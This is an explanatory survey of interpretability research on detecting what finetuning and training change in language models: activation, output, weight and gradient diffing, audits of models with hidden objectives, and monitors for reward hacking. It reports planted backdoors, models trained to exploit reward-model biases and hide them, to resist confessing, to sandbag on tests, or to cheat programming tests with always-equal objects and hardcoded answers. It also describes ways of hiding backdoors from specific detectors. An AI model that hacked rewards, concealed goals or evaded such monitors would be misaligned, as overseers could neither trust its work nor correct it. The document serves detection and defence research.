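Researchers call the comparison of two related models model diffing. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, the two models can be a base model and its finetuned version, or snapshots from a single training run. A simple method comes from Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*. It has three steps:

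1. Run the original and finetuned models on the first five tokens of 10,000 web texts that have nothing to do with the finetuning.
2. At the middle layer, subtract the original model's activations from the finetuned model's, and average the result at each token position.
3. Translate the average difference into a list of related words. Also add it to the finetuned model's activations while the model writes, to see what it then writes about.

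The researchers gave these results to an interpretability agent, a version of GPT-5 with instructions to work out what the finetuning had been for. The agent could also put a few prompts to both models. Another language model graded its conclusion from 1 to 5, where 2 usually meant that the agent had found the general subject and higher grades required specific details. The table compares it with agents that saw only the models' answers:

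| What the agent received | Further prompts allowed | Grade of at least 2 | Grade of at least 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 50 | 39% | 1% |
| Activation differences | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| Activation differences | 5 | 91% | 30% |

Researchers had planted a change in each of the 33 finetuned models. Twenty had trained on documents containing false facts, six on harmful advice, and six on a guessing game with a secret word, while one had acquired a love of cats through subliminal learning. The agent mostly found topics. For instance, the activation differences of a model trained on false facts about baking produced words about cooking. The agent also identified the love of cats without further prompts. For the models trained on harmful advice, an agent could earn a 2 by recognising either the subject or that the advice was bad, so that grade does not show that it had found a change of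 goal.

Minder and colleagues attribute the traces to overfitting. If every training document is about baking, the model can lower its loss by favouring baking in every context. To test this, they took the average difference between the finetuned and original models' activations and replaced the finetuned model's component along that direction with the original model's. This worsened predictions of the finetuning data in all three models tested and improved predictions of ordinary text in two of them.

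This explanation suggests that the method will work less well on more varied training. When the researchers mixed in an equal amount of unrelated text, no agent averaged a grade above 2. Broad chat tuning, which turns a text predictor into a general assistant, left little or no detectable trace. Yet developers most need to detect a change of goal after large, varied runs like this.

Comparing outputs can work even better than comparing activations. In *Diff Mining*, Kocher, West and colleagues (2026) compare a model's next-token scores on ordinary web text before and after finetuning, and count how often each token is among those whose scores rose most. This method found more relevant words than the activation method at every mixture of finetuning text and unrelated text they tried, including one with twice as much unrelated text. In a test on models with planted biases, the words it found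 were related to about a third of the biases.

*Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) compared a method based on sparse autoencoders with one in which a language model describes how two models' behaviour differs. The two performed about equally well, but the language model's descriptions were typically more abstract. That could help in looking for goals, since the same goal can produce very different answers in different situations.

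### Comparing weights

An activation method can miss a change completely if none of the inputs trigger it. Suppose finetuning changes one weight matrix by

ΔW = σ·u·vᵀ

where u and v are vectors and σ is the size of the change. On a layer input x, the layer's output then changes by σ·u·(v·x). If v is (0, 1) and an ordinary text gives the input (1, 0), the output does not change at all. A text containing a secret trigger might give the input (0, 1), and the output would then change by σ·u. The difference in weights contains both u and v, even if nobody has ever run the model on the trigger.

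Zhong and Raghunathan's *Watch the Weights* (2025) follows this reasoning. They use singular value decomposition to split each difference in weights into terms of this form, and take the vectors u of the 20 largest terms from two matrices in every layer. They measure how closely a model's activations align with these vectors during normal conversations, and flag any new input whose alignment falls outside the usual range.

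They tested the method on models with backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a trigger in the prompt switches on. In eight of nine setups, it flagged 93% to 100% of the responses to prompts with the trigger, with under 1% false alarms. In the ninth, it flagged 67%, possibly because the trigger words included "2024" and "OpenAI", which were also common in the normal conversations. It also flagged between 36% and 95% of responses about topics that other researchers had trained models to forget. Researchers had deliberately introduced all of these changes, and the forgetting tests involved changes in knowledge rather than goals.

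Zhong and Raghunathan also examined three ordinary chat models, in which nobody had planted anything. They ran each model on a million conversations and had a language model label every direction based on the conversations that aligned with it most and least. Qwen had 26 directions whose labels mentioned emoji, while OLMo and Llama had one or two. When they gave the models 50 prompts where an emoji would fit, Qwen used one in 50% of its responses, OLMo in 26% and Llama in 6%. The method had found a difference in style that apparently nobody had documented.

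The weights show that something has changed, but labelling a direction and explaining what it does still require activations from suitable inputs. Zhong and Raghunathan acknowledge that this kind of open-ended search cannot find a backdoor unless some of the conversations contain its trigger.

In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) compared weight, activation and output methods on the same models for the first time. They planted five backdoors in Qwen3.5-4B, including a fixed reply, compliance with harmful requests and a negative view of one person. They trained one of the five in two ways, which gave six models, and made a harder version of each, for 12 settings in total. Each method produced ranked lists of words and was scored by how high it ranked a word that named the hidden behaviour, such as "whale" for a model that keeps bringing up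 whales.

The best method compared weights. It translated the main directions of change into words with a matrix that estimates how a small change in one layer's activations affects the final layer. (These are derivatives with respect to activations instead of weights, so they describe the present computation.) It put a relevant word among its first ten in 11 of the 12 settings. But each kind of method had a weakness that the other kinds lacked:

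| Way of hiding the backdoor | Weight differences | Activation and output differences |
|---|---|---|
| Penalise the model for using the backdoor's words on ordinary inputs | mostly unaffected | fail |
| Reorder the network's hidden units | fail | unaffected |

Reordering a layer's units along with their weights does not change the network's function. But subtracting the original weights from the new ones then gives a meaningless result, because it compares unrelated units. The activation methods avoid this problem because they compare the activations passed between layers, whose order stays the same.

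The researchers also trained control models on the same prompts, including the triggers, but with normal answers. The version of the weight method that looks for triggers instead of behaviours ranked the trigger just as highly in the controls. It had detected that a model recognised certain words, which is a change of knowledge, but not that those words would make the model misbehave.

### Audits of models with hidden objectives

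A few experiments have planted something closer to a goal. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a model to exploit errors in reward models and to hide this. Teams of researchers then had to find out what was wrong with the model. Kocher and colleagues describe the challenge as uncovering 52 biases in reward models. These biases concern many kinds of answer, but exploiting them always serves the same end, a higher reward. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) report in *AuditBench* that three of the four teams found the hidden objective.

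Activations can contain quite direct evidence of such an objective. Petrowitsch and colleagues cite a study by Gurnee and colleagues of a model trained to exploit biases in reward models. When Gurnee's team translated the model's activations into words, these included "reward" and "bias". The team used prompts that brought out the behaviour, as the thought experiment would suggest, so someone who did not already suspect the objective might not have seen these words.

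Other audits have been less successful. In one cited by Kocher and colleagues, auditors had to find out which of five models deliberately underperformed on certain tests, and they classified only one correctly.

Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human teams with an AI investigator, so that they could repeat audits many times. They gave Llama 3.3 70B one of 14 hidden behaviours, using two ways of instilling it and two ways of training the model not to confess, which made 56 models in total. Some of the behaviours resemble goals, such as trying to make users emotionally attached. Others are traits or styles, such as becoming more and more peppy as a conversation goes on. The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the model, and in most tests it had one further tool. It succeeded if one of its ten guesses was right:

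| Additional tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Many varied texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Many varied prompts that make the model write the user's side | 53.2% |
| Many varied openings that the model's answer must begin with | 51.6% |
| Steering the model's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools use only the model's text. Tools that examine or change activations helped with some models, depending on how they had been trained. On models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had the weaker training against confessing, these tools raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average. With the stronger training, they lowered it by 3 to 4 percentage points. *The Model Organism Lottery* found a similar dependence on training methods. None of the tools used gradients, so the benchmark does not compare descriptions of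 what a network computes with descriptions of how training would change it.

Activation tools sometimes revealed the right evidence, but the investigator failed to use it. In models that cheat on impossible programming problems by hardcoding the answers to the tests, the tools showed sparse autoencoder features related to the input and output formats of programming contests, but the investigator responded with general questions about puzzles and code. Features helped more with a model that hid its hostility to AI regulation. The investigator discovered this hostility in only 1 of 16 attempts by chatting, but in 8 of 16 when it could see the features. It did better still with a text-only tool that supplied varied openings for the model's answers, succeeding in 15 of 16 attempts.

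### Trait directions across pretraining

These audits examine a model after training. Researchers can also follow a direction in activation space from one training snapshot to the next. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) did this for four traits (evil, sycophancy, impoliteness and humor) across 17 snapshots of OLMo-3-7B. At each snapshot, they had the model continue texts about a character with the trait and texts about a character with the opposite trait. The trait's direction is the difference between the average activations in the two cases. The model learned about these traits from its ordinary training text, without anyone planting them.

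Usable directions for traits such as evil and sycophancy appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining. They may exist earlier, but the method cannot find them until the model writes coherent text. Adding one of these early directions to the activations of the finished chat model still made its answers more evil or sycophantic. The direction for evil reached its full effect after about 12 billion tokens, while the one for humour was still weak at the end of pretraining. Results were similar for another model, Apertus-8B.

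The direction found at the beginning of OLMo-3's training shows that the model can represent and express evil, but not that it has acquired evil goals or that its own behaviour has changed. A model needs some representation of evil to predict what a villain will say. To detect a change in the model's own behaviour, a developer would have to measure how far the activations lie along the direction when the model answers as itself.

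Such a monitor would also need updating during training. The cosine similarity between the earliest directions and those at the end of pretraining was only about 0.3, so a monitor using the earliest directions would register about 30% of a movement along the final ones. The directions changed less and less as training continued, so this problem should be smaller later.

### Signs of reward hacking in activations

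Reward hacking means earning a high score by exploiting flaws in how the score is calculated, without doing the intended task. Model B in the thought experiment would be expected to do this. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) looked for warning signs of reward hacking during reinforcement learning. They trained Qwen2.5-Coder-14B on programming problems whose tests contained three deliberate loopholes, and the model learned to use them during training. For example, a program could pass by returning an object that counts as equal to any expected answer. A complete set of tests, which did not affect the reward, showed which programs worked.

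At each snapshot, they asked the model about the same collection of programs and measured three abilities. They also recorded its activations just before it answered, and measured how far these lay along a direction for each ability. The table shows the training step at which each ability appeared. Frequent hacking did not begin until about step 164:

| Ability | In the activations | In the answers |
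|---|---|---|
| Judging whether a program solves the problem | 22 | 27 |
| Predicting whether the tests will accept it | 43 | 47 |
| Explaining how it exploits a gap in the tests | 96 | 103 |

The activations gave more than 60 steps of warning, but asking the model gave almost as much. The directions came from a snapshot at step 200, when hacking was already common, so somebody monitoring a new kind of training run would not have them in advance.

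The answers predicted future hacking well. Beigi and colleagues calculated how often the model showed all three abilities when asked about hacked programs. Snapshots that hacked less than 5% of the time but scored highly on this measure hacked 37% of the time 20 steps later, compared with 25% for snapshots that already hacked 15–30% of the time but had a low score.

However, these abilities are knowledge and skill, and the experiment shows that behaviour can change while they stay the same. At step 180, the researchers switched a copy of the model to a reward based on the complete tests. Within 20 steps, its hacking rate fell from 40% to 6%, but it could still recognise and explain hacks as well as before. When the loopholes returned after 80 steps, hacking became frequent again within 22 steps.

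This has two possible interpretations. The model's goal may have been a high reward throughout, and its behaviour may have changed only because hacking no longer produced one. Alternatively, training on the correct reward may have changed the goal, and training on the wrong reward may have changed it back quickly because the model could still hack. The behaviour and the measured abilities fit both interpretations. A monitor that tracks only these abilities could therefore miss a change of goal, or report one that did not happen.

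The abilities seem to contribute to hacking. When the researchers removed all three directions from the activations, the hacking rate fell by 26 percentage points, but ordinary coding accuracy fell only from 61% to 59%. Across snapshots, the measure based on the model's answers explained 77% of the variation in how often the model gave misaligned answers to questions unrelated to code. This is the study's best evidence of a change beyond the training task. Both quantities rose during training, so some of the correlation may just reflect the passage of time, although the abilities rose about 45 steps earlier.

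Other researchers have tried to catch hacking while a model is writing its answer. In *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026) finetuned two versions of each of three models, one on examples of reward hacking and one on ordinary instructions. They trained classifiers on sparse autoencoder features to tell the two versions apart, then applied them to models trained on mixtures of the data. When hacking examples made up only 5% of the mixture, the F1 scores were between 0.76 and 0.91, measured against GPT-4o's judgements of the answers.

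The hacking was planted here, and the classifiers learned to recognise which dataset a model had trained on, so they may rely partly on differences in topic or style between the datasets. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026) partly avoids this problem by comparing moments when the model hacks with moments when it declines to, within the same attempt at a task. Movement along the resulting direction was especially erratic shortly before a hack, so sudden swings might be a better warning than a high average.

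### Gradients compared with activations

Gradients can also reveal reward hacking. In the method of Wang, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints*, each of a model's responses gets a fingerprint, which describes how the weights would move if the model trained on that response. The method has four steps:

1. Find the five layers in which the activations change most from the layer before, and add LoRA matrices to them.
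2. Compute the gradient of the loss on the model's own reasoning and answer with respect to these matrices.
3. Compress the gradient to 1,024 numbers with a random projection, and scale the result to length 1.
4. Sort the fingerprints into two groups, and have a strong language model read 16 responses from each to decide which group contains the hacks.

The researchers used three tasks. In the mathematics and programming tasks, they planted a disguised hint that gave away the answer. The third task was a set of multiple-choice logic questions, where a model can earn rewards by guessing, without a planted loophole.

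On the mathematics task, they also compared gradients directly with activations from the same layers. This appears to be the closest published comparison of the two kinds of description for monitoring training. The table gives F1 scores at four snapshots:

| Training step | Gradients, grouped | Activations, grouped | Activations, classifier trained on labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.49 |
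| 10 | 0.76 | 0.66 | 0.49 |
| 15 | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.49 |
| 20 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.52 |

Gradients did better in the first three snapshots. By step 20, about 92% of the responses were hacks, and dividing them into two groups no longer separated hacks from honest answers. It is puzzling that the baseline, a labelled classifier, did worse than the grouping method until step 20 despite having more information. A better classifier might narrow or even reverse the gap.

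An advantage for gradients would make sense, because a weight matrix's gradient combines the layer's activations with information about how the rest of the network uses them.

In the thought experiment, gradients could not distinguish the two models. Wang and colleagues have an easier problem, because they compare different responses from the same model. Relying on a leaked answer involves a different computation from solving the problem, and the gradients can reflect this difference. Their method therefore detects how the model produces an answer, which doesn't establish its goal. A model that hacks when it sees a hint might do so because its goal is to get the reward, or out of a learned habit of using whatever numbers are in the prompt.

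Detecting the hacks was still useful for training. The researchers took a snapshot from early in the mathematics run, when the model solved 30.5% of the problems without relying on the hint, and trained it further on its own correct answers. Choosing these answers at random raised the figure to 32.0%, and choosing them by their gradients raised it to 37.1%. A model trained without hints from the beginning solved 48.4%.

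To find out which responses were hacks, Wang and colleagues replaced the correct hint with a wrong one and checked whether the model's answer was still correct. The wrong hint creates a conflict between solving the problem and following the hint, much as an answer that fools the grader separates model A from model B. A developer who knows enough about a loophole to design this test can test the model's behaviour directly, so internal methods would be most valuable for loopholes that nobody has noticed. The multiple-choice task comes closest to this case, since its loophole was not planted. The gradient method reached F1 scores of about 0.8 on that task, but GPT-5 labelled the responses by judging whether the reasoning was sound, which shows whether the model guessed and not what it was trying to achieve.
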